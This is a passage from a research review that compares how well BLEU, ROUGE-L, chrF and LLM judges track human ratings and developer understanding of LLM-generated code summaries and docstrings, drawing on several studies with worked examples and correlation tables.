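The correlations for ROUGE-L and chrF++ are moderate. Ignoring ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.35 means that ROUGE-L ranked about 68 percent of summary pairs in the same order as the raters, compared with 60 percent for GPT-4o. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.74, so a perfect metric could have reached a correlation of about 0.92 with their average. Noise in the ratings therefore doesn't explain the remaining errors. BLEU did no better than GPT-4o, so the study supports some overlap metrics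 but not the whole group.

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 150 summaries. If we treat the summaries as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Spearman's coefficient is roughly 0.34 to 0.60 for ROUGE-L and 0.09 to 0.39 for GPT-4o. ROUGE-L probably does correlate better with the human ratings than GPT-4o does, but how much better is uncertain. The difference of 0.01 between ROUGE-L and chrF++ is too small to show that either is better.

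GPT-4o did even worse when asked to choose the better of two summaries or declare a tie. It matched the raters' preference in 25 percent of cases, while random guessing would have matched it in 33 percent. When Wang and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4o gave the same verdict only 16 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the judges did badly because many of the models explained the code step by step instead of summarising it. People marked these explanations down, and ROUGE-L and chrF++ also scored them low because most of their wording was not in the short reference. The judges treated the extra detail as thoroughness.

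In one example, the model summarized a Java method that went through the files in a directory. The summary ran to several paragraphs and covered internal object names, error logging and a message printed in debug mode. Wang and colleagues thought it needed only one sentence, saying that the method iterates over a directory stream and filters out non-directory files. The raters gave the long version 2.75. GPT-4o gave it 5 and called it "extremely clear, concise, and well-structured".

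Other results from the same study fit this explanation. GPT-4o's Spearman coefficient was 0.71 for translated code and 0.55 for generated code, so it wasn't a poor judge on every task. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's coefficient was negative for summaries, which means it tended to score summaries higher when people rated them lower. A general bias toward long answers would produce both results.

BLEU fits less well, because extra words lower its score too. Its problem may be that, without smoothing, a good paraphrase and a rambling explanation can both score zero. A plain word count might also have matched the ratings about as well as ROUGE-L did. The study did not include that baseline, so we can't tell how much of ROUGE-L's 0.48 came from the content of the summaries and how much from their length.

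### Better agreement on what a summary contains

Crupi and colleagues chose the longest Java and Python functions in a code generation benchmark, because good summaries matter most for long functions. CodeLlama in three sizes, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo summarised 99 functions in each language. Together with the developers' own comments, this gave 1,163 summaries. Nine people with master's degrees in computing rated them. They agreed much more on content adequacy than the raters in Roy and colleagues' data, so their ratings are a better standard for testing judges.

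The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-4-turbo's score and the median of the three human ratings.

| Quality | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Fluency and understandability | 0.29 | 0.44 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' correlations, because a judge that is consistently too generous lowers alpha but not a Spearman coefficient. Even so, 0.58 and 0.63 suggest much better agreement than GPT-4o's Spearman coefficient of 0.25. Both figures come from the one prompt out of four that worked best overall for GPT-4-turbo, so they slightly overstate its agreement with people. With the other prompts, alpha for content adequacy ranged from 0.42 to 0.60. Smaller judges failed here as well. GPT-3.5-turbo reached only 0.18 for Java and 0.17 for Python, and the CodeLlama models showed almost no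 agreement with people.

For Java, GPT-4-turbo's average content adequacy scores also ranked the five LLMs in the same order as people did. The only difference was that GPT-4-turbo rated the developers' own comments last, while people rated them slightly above those of the smallest CodeLlama model.

Crupi and colleagues mention that metrics such as BLEU correlate poorly with human judgement, but they cite older studies for this and calculated no correlations of their own. Their results therefore conflict with Wang and colleagues' only on how good the judges are. They don't show whether ROUGE-L or chrF++ would have done better or worse than GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries.

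### Why the results might differ

The form of the summaries probably explains much of the difference between the judges' results. Sun and colleagues' models had four example comments to imitate, which made long explanations unlikely. In Crupi and colleagues' Java data, every model averaged between 4.45 and 4.92 out of 5 for conciseness, so unnecessary detail was rarely a problem there either. Only Wang and colleagues report many step-by-step explanations, and only in their study did all the judges do badly. *Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* (2025) also attributes its low BLEU and ROUGE scores to LLM comments being wordier than human ones. Its authors treated the low scores as a fault in the metrics, whereas Wang and colleagues' raters did consider the wordy summaries worse.

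Agreement between the judge and people also depends on which quality people rated. Crupi and colleagues compared the two on content adequacy and conciseness separately, and agreement was much lower on conciseness. A step-by-step explanation can contain everything important about a function, so it could deserve a high score for content adequacy even if it is too long. Wang and colleagues' overall score combined content with readability, so a judge that did not penalize excessive length would get the overall score wrong even if it scored the content correctly.

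Wang and colleagues' raters could see the reference but GPT-4o could not, which may have helped ROUGE-L and chrF++. A rater who sees a short reference might mark a summary down for going far beyond it, and only a method that uses the reference can measure that difference. However, Sun and colleagues' raters also saw the reference, and overlap metrics still did badly. The reference was unlabelled, though, and the raters often scored it below the LLM summaries, so they did not treat it as the correct answer. Giving GPT-4o the reference would test this explanation. Robinson and Kummerfeld found that the reference made no significant difference to Claude's ratings of older summaries, so seeing the reference might not have helped GPT-4o much.

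Reference quality is a stronger explanation for the metrics' results. Both teams took their Java and Python functions from CodeXGLUE. Sun and colleagues used a random sample. Wang and colleagues found in early trials that many references were wrong, so they required each reference to have at least 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) and checked every selected example by hand. Better references help ROUGE-L and chrF++ but don't affect a judge that isn't given them.

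In *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025), people rated ten anonymous comments for each piece of code. The human-written references scored 3.67 for usefulness and 3.35 for consistency with the code, lower than all six LLMs on both. *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025) compared metrics with human ratings of descriptions of code changes. Reference-based metrics matched the ratings more closely on a high-quality subset of the data, though LLM judges still matched them better. Robinson and Kummerfeld also found that overlap metrics did much worse when references were poor.

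A researcher who runs ROUGE-L on the ordinary CodeXGLUE test set should therefore expect a correlation below 0.48. *Precision in Practice* (2026) similarly argues that BLEU and ROUGE-L can indicate whether a summary is acceptable to a company when the references have passed the company's own review, but are less reliable with references from open-source projects. The paper gives this as a reason for its choice of metrics and does not test it against human ratings. Careful references are not enough by themselves. Programmers had written each reference for the LLM-written summaries that Robinson and Kummerfeld re-analysed specifically for that purpose, yet BLEU's correlation was 0.07 and ROUGE-L's was 0.22.

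The correlations also depend on how the teams grouped the summaries. Each of Sun and colleagues' coefficients covers 50 summaries by one model in one language, while Wang and colleagues pooled summaries by twelve models. If one model usually rambles and another usually writes tidy summaries, a metric that can only tell these two styles apart will correlate with the pooled ratings, even if it can't rank the summaries within each model. Some of ROUGE-L's 0.48 may come from such differences between models. But pooling would not have helped BLEU and ROUGE-L in Sun and colleagues' data, because both metrics gave higher scores to the models that people rated lower.

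None of the three studies changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The most plausible reading is that ROUGE-L and chrF++ are useful for detecting answers in the wrong form if the references are sound. They are much less useful for choosing between short summaries. Sun and colleagues' result is a strong reason for caution there, because the model that people liked least got the highest BLEU and ROUGE-L scores.

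### Reports that BLEU rises with human preference

Farjana and colleagues' review found more mixed results. Of the studies with human or LLM evaluation, about 43 percent reported strong agreement between those evaluations and overlap scores, and about 57 percent reported weak or inconsistent agreement. However, these groups combine very different kinds of evidence.

According to the review's descriptions, three studies with human raters reported that overlap scores and preferences moved together:

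- Shin and colleagues had 27 graduate students and 10 practitioners work with GPT-4 through conversational prompts. BLEU rose by 8.3 points, in line with the participants' ratings.
- Zhou and colleagues had 12 experts rate summaries by a neural network that looks up similar code. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR improved along with the ratings. The network was an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of model than an LLM.
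- Imani and colleagues surveyed over 30 practitioners about commit messages. Messages from systems with higher BLEU and METEOR scores also got higher ratings, but ROUGE-L reflected people's preferences less well.

The review gives no correlation coefficient for any of the three metrics and describes only trends that match human ratings. This is weak evidence when there are few systems. A metric that scores at random will match the human ranking of two systems half the time, and of three systems one time in six. New systems are also often much better than the older ones they are compared with, and large improvements are the easiest for a metric to detect. Matching trends also don't show whether a metric can identify a good individual summary.

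Some of the negative evidence is equally indirect. Dhulshette and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE had correlations of about 0.25 to 0.45 with an LLM judge's scores, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for BERTScore and another measure of semantic similarity. Because the judge was an LLM, these figures only show agreement between automatic methods. Zhang and colleagues found that people judged an LLM's commit message the best in 78 percent of cases, even though BLEU and ROUGE had improved only modestly. This result shows that the metrics and human judgments differ, but not by how much.

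Sun and colleagues' study is the review's clearest example of a correlation between overlap scores and human ratings of LLM-written code summaries. The 43 percent should therefore not count as nearly half of the evidence in favour of BLEU.

### Related tasks and newer models

*Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* compares metrics and LLM judges with human ratings of commit messages, another kind of short text about code. It separates what a message says about a change from why the developer made it. LLM judges reached Spearman correlations with the human ratings of 0.65 for the "what" and 0.78 for the "why". METEOR was the best reference-based metric, but its correlation for the "what" was only moderate, and BLEU's was the lowest. All the reference-based metrics did poorly on the "why", which a developer can express in many ways.

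*Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches* (2025) reports Spearman correlations with human scores for review comments on proposed code. The correlations were 0.22 for BLEU and 0.25 for ROUGE, compared with 0.47 for ChatGPT's scores and 0.49 for DeepSeekCoder's. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) also tested metrics on review comments, using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. ROUGE-L's kappa with human judgements was 0.21, and LLM-based metrics did substantially better.

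These results are closer to Sun and colleagues' than to Wang and colleagues', but they are only partial evidence about documentation. Two good reviewers may notice different problems in the same code, so a single reference is an even less complete standard for a review comment than for a docstring.

Some work with newer models doesn't compare overlap metrics with human ratings. Farjana and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that evaluated documentation for whole repositories and used no overlap metrics. GPT-5 and Claude 4 judged the documentation, and DeepSeek V3.1 settled disagreements. The judges' scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.84 with ratings by two of the study's authors. This suggests that newer judges can do well on longer documentation, though the two raters had worked on the system and were not independent.

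*Context Matters* (Petrachini, de França and Araújo, 2026) tested how much surrounding code an LLM should see when it writes a docstring. The study used GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, on 6,932 methods from 12 established Python projects. BLEU, ROUGE-1, METEOR and BERTScore measured how close each generated docstring was to the original, and a Claude model ranked the originals against the generated versions. The generated docstrings were closest to the originals when the models could see the rest of the class or file with its documentation intact.

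The models may have got more information about the code from the nearby documentation, or they may only have picked up the project's usual wording. An overlap score would rise in either case. Petrachini and colleagues treat the original docstring as a stand-in for what the developer intended, and overlap is a reasonable measure of closeness to that. Sun and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the closest docstring is the one people would rate highest.

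## What makes a score and a human judgement disagree?

Several separate causes can pull a score away from a human judgement, and each dataset contains them in different amounts. This is one reason why ROUGE-L could do well in one study of LLM-written summaries and badly in another. A small function shows most of them:

```python
def is_stale(entry, limit):
    """Returns True if the entry is older than limit milliseconds"""
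    return now_ms() - entry.saved_at > limit
```

The table scores five candidates against this docstring, using unsmoothed BLEU, the ordinary F-score for ROUGE-L and β = 2 for chrF.

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns True if the entry is older than limit seconds | No | 88.0 | 0.90 | 85.6 |
| Returns True if the entry is not older than limit milliseconds | No | 70.2 | 0.95 | 93.3 |
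| Returns True if the entry is older than limit milliseconds and False if it is newer or exactly that old | Yes | 45.6 | 0.67 | 86.9 |
| Returns True if the entry is stale | Yes, but vague | 52.7 | 0.71 | 50.2 |
| Checks whether a saved item has outlived its allowed age | Yes | 0 | 0 | 14.5 |

As in the earlier example of a function that searches for a user, all three metrics score the false candidates far above the true paraphrase. BLEU and ROUGE-L also score the vague candidate above the detailed one, but chrF scores the detailed one much higher. Faulty references, paraphrases and single wrong words therefore distort all three scores in much the same way, while extra detail lowers BLEU and ROUGE-L much more than chrF.

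### References that are wrong or thin

Suppose `is_stale` once worked in seconds, and a developer changed the code to milliseconds but didn't update the docstring. The candidate with "seconds" would match the reference exactly and get a BLEU score of 100, while the correct candidate would get 88.0. ROUGE-L and chrF would also score the false one higher.

Some references in the standard datasets are bad enough to cause this. *Automatic Code Summarization via ChatGPT* (2023) notes that earlier researchers found comments in CodeSearchNet that had nothing to do with the code, and cleaned the data. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, list the filters behind CodeXGLUE, the cleaned version. These remove code that a parser can't read, and descriptions that are not in English, contain strings such as "http://", or are shorter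 than 3 or longer than 256 tokens. No filter checks whether a description is true, so wrong ones can remain, and Wang and colleagues found some there.

A reference can also be accurate but lack detail. The original docstrings that Petrachini and colleagues collected had a median length of 94 characters. For about 1,000 functions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank the original against two docstrings from another LLM, one written with the surrounding documentation visible and one without. A random ranking would put the original first a third of the time. Claude put it first in 52 to 53 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o-mini's docstrings and 42 to 47 percent with DeepSeek V3.2's, but only 8 to 10 percent with Gemini 3 Flash's.

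The originals that came first tended to be longer, with a median length of about 160 characters in the comparisons with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, and 257 to 316 in those with Gemini. Claude's explanations suggest that information mattered more than length. Claude preferred one 526-character original because only that text mentioned that the function does nothing in a certain case.

If Claude's rankings are right, Gemini's docstrings were usually better than the references that the overlap metrics compared them with. Even so, Gemini had the highest average BLEU, ROUGE-1, METEOR and BERTScore in every condition, and Claude also ranked it best of the three models. A thin reference therefore doesn't always make a comparison between systems misleading.

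The evidence for Claude's rankings is limited, though. Two of the study's authors ranked 20 sets of docstrings, and Claude agreed with each of them about which generated version was better in 65 to 70 percent of cases. The two authors hardly agreed with each other on the full rankings (alpha = 0.11).

### True summaries in different words

All three metrics give the paraphrase of the `is_stale` docstring little or no credit. chrF gives partial credit for related word forms, but this doesn't help when two texts use different words for the same idea. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2026) lists BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and chrF among the metrics that fail on such descriptions, but presents this as a known weakness and doesn't test it.

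Gros and colleagues roughly measured this effect using 40 pairs of methods from different programming libraries, such as the Java testing frameworks JUnit and TestNG. A machine-learning tool had matched the methods in each pair as equivalent, so their descriptions should mean the same thing, but the average BLEU score was only about 32. Comments on two different methods from the same class averaged about 22. The 10-point gap is approximate, because the matched descriptions were much shorter and some matches may have been wrong, but it is small for the difference between describing the same behaviour and describing something else.

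Researchers devised embedding metrics partly to solve this problem, but on real summaries these metrics often give results similar to BLEU's. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated BLEU and BERTScore for descriptions of Python functions by CodeT5, a small model trained on code, and by the general-purpose LLMs PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The Pearson correlation between the two metrics was 0.78 for individual descriptions and 0.87 across 25 averages for different models and versions of the code. They concluded that reporting both metrics adds very little.

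That conclusion is too strong for individual summaries. A correlation of 0.78 leaves about 40 percent of the variation in one metric unexplained by the other, and some of that variation could come from paraphrases that BLEU misses. Robinson and Kummerfeld found that the better embedding metrics matched human ratings more closely than BLEU did. Two metrics can also agree without either being right, and Haldar and Hockenmaier collected no human ratings to check them against.

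BERTScore also has a narrow range. Its median was 84 for a description and its own reference and 75 for two unrelated descriptions, so a score of 75, which may look good, was typical of a description of the wrong function. BLEU gave most unrelated pairs a score of zero.

### Extra detail

The third candidate in the table adds that an entry exactly as old as the limit does not count as stale. Someone calling the function might need to know this, but the extra words reduce BLEU from 100 to 45.6.

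LLM-generated docstrings are often much longer than the originals. When Petrachini and colleagues showed the models only the function, the median generated docstring had 586 characters, over six times the median for the originals. The medians were 312 for Gemini, 586 for GPT-4o-mini and 1,029 for DeepSeek. BLEU averaged 0.06 out of 1, or about 6 on the table's scale.

Length alone can limit a docstring's score on some metrics. Suppose a docstring contains the whole reference word for word but is six times as long. At most a sixth of its n-grams can match, so BLEU cannot exceed about 17. Recall is perfect, but the ROUGE-1 F-score cannot exceed 0.29. chrF can reach about 50. A low BLEU score for such a long docstring is weak evidence that the reference's content is missing.

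Longer docstrings scored lower in the study, but the Spearman correlations between length and the four metrics were weak (−0.10 to −0.34), so length was only part of the explanation.

A low score for a long docstring can also be fair. One property in the study, from the Python library requests, contains a single line of code:

```python
@property
def apparent_encoding(self):
    return chardet.detect(self.content)['encoding']
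```

The original docstring states only that the chardet library provides the apparent encoding. When DeepSeek was given the rest of the file with its documentation, it added the return type and the fact that other code uses this value when no encoding is set. Claude ranked this version first. Without the documentation, DeepSeek added advice about HTTP headers and memory use that the code did not support, and Claude ranked that version last. An overlap metric lowers the score for both kinds of addition. Claude criticised wordiness in 54 percent of its explanations and praised detail in under 2 percent, so extra text often lowered a docstring's ranking as well as its score.

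*Leveraging Design-Aware Context in Large Language Models for Code Comment Generation* reports low scores for detailed comments on C and C++ code. Five LLMs wrote comments with different kinds of context, including a project's design documents and a syntax tree, which represents the code's grammatical structure. The researchers compared these comments with ones that professionals had labelled useful. With only the code as context, OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.14 for BLEU, 0.32 for ROUGE-L and 0.71 for CodeBERTScore, a version of BERTScore for code. The researchers attributed the low overlap scores to wordiness and relied on embedding-based metrics instead.

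They did not test the effect of length separately, and the higher CodeBERTScore doesn't show that it is the better metric. BERTScore was high even for unrelated texts in Haldar and Hockenmaier's data, and CodeBERTScore works in a similar way. The more useful question is whether each metric ranks the comments correctly. The study also timed 22 computer science students as they fixed bugs in code with these comments. These are the results for o3:

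| Context given to o3 | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Average minutes to fix a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and design documents | 0.22 | 0.38 | 17.1 |
| Code | 0.14 | 0.32 | 19.8 |
| Code, syntax tree and design documents | 0.11 | 0.27 | 24.0 |
| Code and syntax tree | 0.09 | 0.16 | 24.7 |

Both metrics rank the four contexts in the same order as the students' times. ROUGE-L does this for four of the five LLMs, and for GPT-4o it only swaps the two best contexts, whose times were a minute apart. ROUGE-L therefore still ranked the more helpful comments higher, even though it gives wordy comments low scores. This was an easy test, because including the syntax tree made the comments much worse. The researchers also added each bug after the LLM had written the comment, so the comment described the code without the bug, and the times partly reflect how well it exposed the mismatch.

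### Phrases that many comments share

The comment "Returns True if the entry is stale" tells readers little more than the function's name does. It gets a BLEU score of 52.7 because its first six words match the reference's, and many comments on other functions begin similarly.

Gros and colleagues found that three-word phrases repeat far more often in code comments than in the English side of a German–English translation dataset. Common examples include "returns true if", "creates a new" and "factory method for". When they replaced the most frequent phrases with random tokens, BLEU generally fell further for comments than for translations. A system can therefore raise its BLEU score a lot by learning a few stock phrases, whether or not it describes the particular function correctly.

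They also tested a simple baseline in which a search engine with default settings finds the most similar code in the training data and returns its comment. The table compares this baseline's BLEU scores with published scores for neural networks. Each row uses its own version of BLEU, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | Retrieved text | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCom1 (Java comments) | 45.6 | 44.6 |
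| DocString2 (Python docstrings) | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| FunCom1 (Java comments) | 18.1 | 19.6 |
| CodeNN (titles of C# questions) | 7.6 | 20.4 |
| German–English news | 2.2 | 42.7 |

The baseline beat the neural network on three of the seven comment datasets in the full comparison. It failed completely at translation, where a sentence from another article is rarely the right answer. Part of its success with comments is probably legitimate, because software projects contain many near-copies of the same function, and a comment on one copy may suit another. Gros and colleagues suggest that the baseline did badly on CodeNN because that dataset comes from Stack Overflow, which discourages repeated questions.

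Comments on different methods can score well against each other because they share wording. Pairs of comments on randomly chosen methods had an average BLEU score of about 3 when the methods came from different projects, a few points more when they came from the same project, and about 22 when they came from the same class. The same-class average was close to the best published results on some datasets, so a system that described the wrong method in the right class could get a respectable score.

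Similar wording is also a weaker sign of correctness for comments than for translations. Changing a plus sign to a multiplication sign can turn a sum into a product, so two nearly identical functions may need different comments. Gros and colleagues took random pairs of examples and compared the similarity of their inputs with the similarity of their outputs. Among pairs with some overlap in both, the Spearman correlation was 0.70 for translation and no more than 0.15 for any comment dataset. The contrast applies only to those pairs, because most random sentences have nothing in common, and across all 10,000 pairs the correlation for translation was 0.02.

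An LLM can also pick up a project's style from the documentation in its prompt. Petrachini and colleagues gave each model the same class or file with and without its documentation, always removing the docstring that the model had to write. They measured the difference with an effect size, r, for which 0.1 is weak and 0.3 is medium. For Gemini, seeing the documentation had an effect of 0.18 to 0.26 on the four similarity metrics but only 0.11 on Claude's preference. They concluded that Gemini had adopted the project's conventions, which raised its docstrings' similarity to the originals more than their quality.

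Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the overlap between Gemini's vocabulary and that of the surrounding documentation rose only from 0.042 to 0.046, on a scale where 1 would mean identical sets of words. The other two models show no such clear gap, with effects of 0.06 to 0.20 on the metrics and 0.08 to 0.16 on Claude's preference. However, the effect sizes come from different statistical tests on samples of different sizes. Style is a plausible explanation for one model's results, but Petrachini and colleagues did not measure it directly. It still needs a direct test, such as having people rate two docstrings with the same content in different styles.

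### Words from the function's name

Developers usually choose names that describe what a function does, and their docstrings often repeat those words. One function in CodeXGLUE begins like this:

```python
def get_vid_from_url(url):
```

A model could write "Gets the video ID from a URL" without seeing any more code. That is probably close to the reference, but it leaves out which websites and URL formats the function can handle.

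Haldar and Hockenmaier measured the proportion of each reference's tokens that also appeared in the code. BLEU generally rose with this proportion, though less clearly for Llama 2 than for CodeT5. When none of the reference's tokens appeared in the code, about half of the generated descriptions scored zero on BLEU.

They then changed the code that each model had to describe. They scrambled the function's name by moving each letter one place along the alphabet, or replaced it with the name of another function. In other versions they deleted keywords, operators and punctuation, or deleted everything except the line with the name and arguments. These are the BLEU scores for two of the models:

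| Code shown to the model | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.2 | 22.4 |
| Scrambled function name | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Another function's name | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| No keywords, operators or punctuation | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| Only the name and arguments | 11.9 | 18.2 |

A model can get most of the available BLEU score without the code that shows what a function does. With none of the function's body in the input, Llama 2 kept 81 percent of its BLEU score and PaLM 2 kept 62 percent. These results don't show that the models normally ignore the body, since Llama 2 lost only about one point when the function's name was scrambled or replaced with another function's name.

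Someone rating a summary for usefulness may care most about what the function's name doesn't reveal, such as an unusual return value. A metric can't give extra weight to the words describing such details, because it doesn't use the code. The study had no human ratings, so it shows how scores and usefulness could differ but not by how much.

The same problem should affect ROUGE and chrF, because both scores also rise when the name and the reference share words. However, chrF treats identifiers differently because it depends less on tokenisation. It matches most of the characters in `max_age` and "max age", while BLEU and ROUGE find no match if the program splits text only at spaces.

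### One wrong word

Both false candidates in the first table would mislead a programmer, one about the unit of time and the other about when the function returns True. The scores fall according to how much text changed and, for BLEU, where it changed. Replacing "milliseconds" with "seconds" at the end of the sentence reduces BLEU to 88.0. Replacing "older" with "newer" nearer the middle reduces it to 65.8, because this breaks more of the longer word sequences that BLEU counts. ROUGE-L is 0.90 for both.

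chrF depends on spelling instead. If the false candidate had "hours" instead of "seconds", its BLEU score would still be 88.0, but chrF would fall from 85.6 to 77.2. The candidate with "seconds" does better only because all of its letters also occur in "milliseconds". This is a particular weakness for documentation because many opposites in programming look alike, such as "valid" and "invalid", "lock" and "unlock", or "encode" and "decode".

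The direct way to measure this problem is to plant errors in correct comments and record how far each score falls. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, did this for six other kinds of text, including translations, summaries and image captions. Their 34 types of change included adding "not", altering numbers and appending irrelevant words, along with harmless changes such as swapping in a synonym. Fifteen people with a background in language processing rated how much each type of change altered the meaning. For each one, the researchers calculated

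s = (h′ − h) − (f′ − f)

where h and h′ are the human scores before and after the change, f and f′ are the metric's scores, and all four run from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that the metric changed as much as people thought it should. If people lowered the score of the `is_stale` candidate with "not" by 0.9, s for chrF would be about −0.83, because chrF drops by only 0.07.

The study covered 25 metrics, including BLEU, ROUGE-L and chrF++, and found that their scores disagreed with human judgements of several of the changes. It shows that the method works, but the disagreements may be larger or smaller for code comments.

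Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, planted errors in code summaries. They instructed ChatGPT to write long summaries of 1,825 Python and 230 Java functions, each with at least one false or irrelevant statement. One summary described the return value of a function called `convert_to_idn` as a list of URL components, although the code joins the components and returns a string. Three LLMs proposed a rating for each summary's factual consistency from 1 to 5, and three people checked and corrected it. Spearman's correlations with the final ratings were:

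| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| METEOR | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Simple LLM judge | 0.41 | 0.36 |

The Python results for the first four methods are close to what random scores would give. The comparison probably favours the LLM judge somewhat, because LLMs proposed the ratings that people then corrected. Since every summary was meant to contain an error, the ratings may have varied less than they would in ordinary use, which would lower all the correlations. The study did not compare each summary with a corrected version, so it can't show how many points an error takes off a score.

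In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (Katzy, Huang and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 12,500 comments as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Five code models had written the comments in five languages, including English. The researchers also replaced comments with random tokens. The overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR scored most of this random text close to zero, while the embedding metrics often scored it as highly as real comments. But the overlap metrics did not clearly separate correct comments from incorrect ones, because correct comments tended to score only slightly higher and the two groups had many scores in the same range.

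Overlap metrics can therefore detect gibberish but not a false statement in a fluent comment. None of these experiments compares BLEU, ROUGE and chrF on the same code comments before and after an error is introduced, and the two experiments on code don't include chrF. chrF's formula implies that it gives higher scores to opposites with similar spellings, but how often this changes a ranking of real documentation systems is unknown.

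## Do high scores mean documentation that developers find useful?

Ratings show what people think of a comment, which can differ from how well they work with it. *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization* (Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues, 2020) measured both and compared programmers' understanding of code with BLEU and ROUGE scores. Programmers understood code slightly better with human-written summaries than with machine-written ones, but did not rate the human-written ones clearly higher.

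### Answering questions about code

Of the 45 participants, 35 were undergraduates and the rest were graduate students and developers with under five years of professional experience. Each participant saw ten Java methods drawn at random from a set of 50. Each method came with a summary written by either its developer or a neural network from 2019, chosen at random. Participants answered three open questions about each method, such as what data it modifies or what would happen if a certain value changed. Four graders scored the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness.

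Answers averaged 3.52 with human-written summaries and 3.40 with machine-written ones (p = 0.029), but the time participants took did not differ significantly. Their ratings of the summaries, on a scale from 1 to 5, also did not differ significantly between the two kinds (p = 0.108). The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly (Spearman correlation of −0.02), so participants apparently could not tell which summaries were helping them.

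The paper's abstract reports no correlation between performance and BLEU or ROUGE, but its results section gives weak positive correlations of 0.14 for BLEU and 0.15 for ROUGE, both with p-values below 0.001. Those p-values are consistent with a test that treats all 564 answers given with machine-written summaries as independent. The answers concern at most 50 summaries, each with a single BLEU score, and a correlation of 0.15 among 50 independent points could easily be due to chance. The data are therefore consistent with a weak relationship or none.

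This result is weak evidence against the metrics, because participants could read the code itself and changing the source of the summary moved the average answer by only 0.12 points. If summaries have little effect on the answers, no measure of a summary can predict the answers well. The answers may also depend on how hard each method is. A better test would measure the difference between the answers given with the human-written and machine-written summaries of each method, and check whether it was smaller when the machine-written summary scored higher.

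Two of the paper's examples show that BLEU can underrate a correct summary and overrate a garbled one. The network correctly described a method that copies the contents of an entry, but its summary scored zero because the developer's comment was only "begin UML doc". For a method that sorts part of a list, the network wrote "sorts the receiver according to the order of the order by the". That summary scored 0.06 out of 1, which put it in the top half of the two-million-method dataset.

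Participants also wrote a missing method for a data structure, using summaries of its other methods as a guide. Stapleton and colleagues report no significant differences on this task, but the summaries may have affected how participants wrote the method for a graph class. The class stored its connections in a matrix that the machine-written summaries did not mention. Only 20 percent of the people who saw those summaries used the matrix, compared with 75 percent of those who saw the human-written ones.

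The experiment supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Most participants were students at a university that mainly teaches C and C++, and some were wary of a survey about Java. The researchers chose inexperienced programmers because they expected documentation to matter more to them. No group worked without summaries, so the experiment does not show whether the machine-written ones helped at all. The p-value of 0.029 is probably too low, because it was calculated as if three answers by one person about one method were independent. The network was also much weaker than an LLM, and its mistakes were often obvious.

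### Liking and understanding documentation written by GPT-4

An experiment with GPT-4 offers a partial comparison. In *Can Developers Prompt?*, Kruse, Puhlfürß and Maalej (2024) studied how 20 professional developers and 30 computing students used the model to generate documentation. Half wrote their own prompts, and the other half clicked a button that ran a prepared prompt with a template and three examples from the same software project.

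Each participant worked on two short Python functions. For each one, they answered two true-or-false questions, wrote their own comment, generated documentation with GPT-4 and then answered the same questions again. They also rated the generated text from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows each group's total correct answers, out of 50 per function.

| | Own prompt | Prepared prompt |
|---|---|---|
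| *Function 1 (easy)* | | |
| Usefulness for developers | 4.12 | 4.44 |
| Helpfulness for understanding the code | 4.52 | 4.32 |
| Correct answers before and after | 42, then 43 | 47, then 44 |
| *Function 2 (harder)* | | |
| Usefulness for developers | 3.52 | 4.60 |
| Helpfulness for understanding the code | 4.00 | 4.60 |
| Correct answers before and after | 25, then 43 | 27, then 39 |

For the harder function, people rated the documentation from the prepared prompt much higher, including for how well it helped them understand the code. But the group with the lower-rated documentation gained more correct answers. Two questions per function are too few to show that the lower-rated documentation worked better, but the result does show that documentation can get clearly higher ratings without a matching gain in understanding.

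The prepared prompt produced short, consistent docstrings, while prompts such as "Explain the function" produced long prose. About half of the people writing their own prompts needed more than one attempt to get a usable comment. Many of the professionals solved this by including the word "docstring". Participants complained that long explanations took more time to read and added little, but short ones sometimes left out what a reader needed. One question about the easy function was whether it takes an iterable, Python's term for anything a program can loop over. Correct answers fell from 47 to 41 across the two groups, and Kruse and colleagues observed that the documentation confused many people because it did not use that term.

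They did not calculate BLEU or ROUGE. The prepared prompt would probably have scored higher on both, because its examples showed GPT-4 the format and style of the project's own comments. The scores would then have matched what people liked, but not clearly what they understood.

The experiment also cannot show how much the documentation itself helped, because everyone had worked with the code for longer when they answered the questions a second time. No group received human-written documentation, and no group worked without documentation. *COMCAT* (2024), which describes a tool that selects places in a C or C++ file that need a comment and prompts an LLM to write one, comes closer to measuring the benefit. In an experiment with 30 people, the tool improved performance on comprehension tasks by an average of 12 percent for 87 percent of the developers. This is evidence that LLM-written comments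 can help, but it does not show that comments with higher overlap scores help more.

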